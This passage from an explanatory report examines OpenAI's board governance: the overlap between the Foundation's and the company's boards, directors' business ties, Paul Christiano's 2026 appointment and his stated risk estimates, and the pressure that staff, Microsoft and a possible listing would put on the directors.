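Taylor still chairs the Foundation's board and also chairs the company's. D'Angelo remains a director. Summers resigned in November 2025, after the release of emails between him and Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Fortune (2025) reported that Summers was "deeply ashamed" of his actions and that Harvard had begun a new investigation. His departure was unrelated to AI and did not change the board's powers.

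In July 2026 David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointments as preparation for an initial public offering, which may come as soon as 2027. The two men bring financial experience but no obvious help with the technical questions the safety committee faces.

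By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard by campaigners. This overlap keeps the Foundation informed, since most of its directors see whatever the company's board sees. But it weakens the Foundation's legal power in practice, because if the Foundation ever had to remove the company's directors for failing to act, most of the people voting would be judging their own conduct. OpenAI has agreed to train these directors every year in the duties they owe to each board. The company's own chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers.

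Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. The campaigners behind the scorecard note that Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI, and that D'Angelo holds a stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers. These ties give a director something to lose in a dispute with management, though they do not prove that the director will be lenient. OpenAI's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

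The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met that condition in September 2026 by naming Paul Christiano, who led its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. The Foundation said he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

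Christiano accepted the seat with reservations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years, and stressed that the figures were subjective. He wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He was also encouraged by how seriously the other directors and OpenAI's leaders took the problem.

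His appointment largely answers the old complaint that the board lacked expertise, and it should make the committee harder to mislead. It does not add to the Foundation's legal powers, and he and Kolter have only two of the 11 votes on its board. He has some influence beyond his vote because outsiders would notice if he left in protest.

### Pressure from staff and investors

OpenAI's board has not tried to remove its chief executive since 2023, so nobody knows whether a second attempt would succeed. The two delays Kolter described are weak evidence, because employees are unlikely to resign over a model released a few weeks late. Dismissing Altman or holding back an important product for a year would be a much harder test for the directors.

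Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat in July 2024. This removed an investor's representative from the boardroom, but it also meant that Microsoft could again learn of a decision too late to prepare for it. The seat had never been the main source of Microsoft's influence. In 2025 the company could have blocked the restructuring, but it agreed in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported. With a stake that large, Microsoft would have strong reason to intervene if the directors again put OpenAI at risk.

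The Foundation also has a lot to lose. Its shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). An employee walkout would reduce the value of these assets, which pay for its charitable work. Directors who put safety first would have to accept that loss, and their colleagues would probably raise it with them.

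A public listing would probably add to the pressure. If the special shares survive the listing, they would keep new shareholders from choosing the company's directors. Shareholders could still sell, and if the share price fell, employees would see within hours how much a board decision had cost them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the special shares and the safety committee's contractual rights will continue after a listing.

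The directors can reduce the threat of a walkout by preparing for it. Lenkov recommended in 2023 that OpenAI plan for Altman's succession, with "not only a Plan B but a Plan C as well". The four directors would have been in a much stronger position in November 2023 if they had had a respected successor ready to take over and evidence they could show to senior managers. The governance changes OpenAI announced in March 2024 did not include a succession plan.
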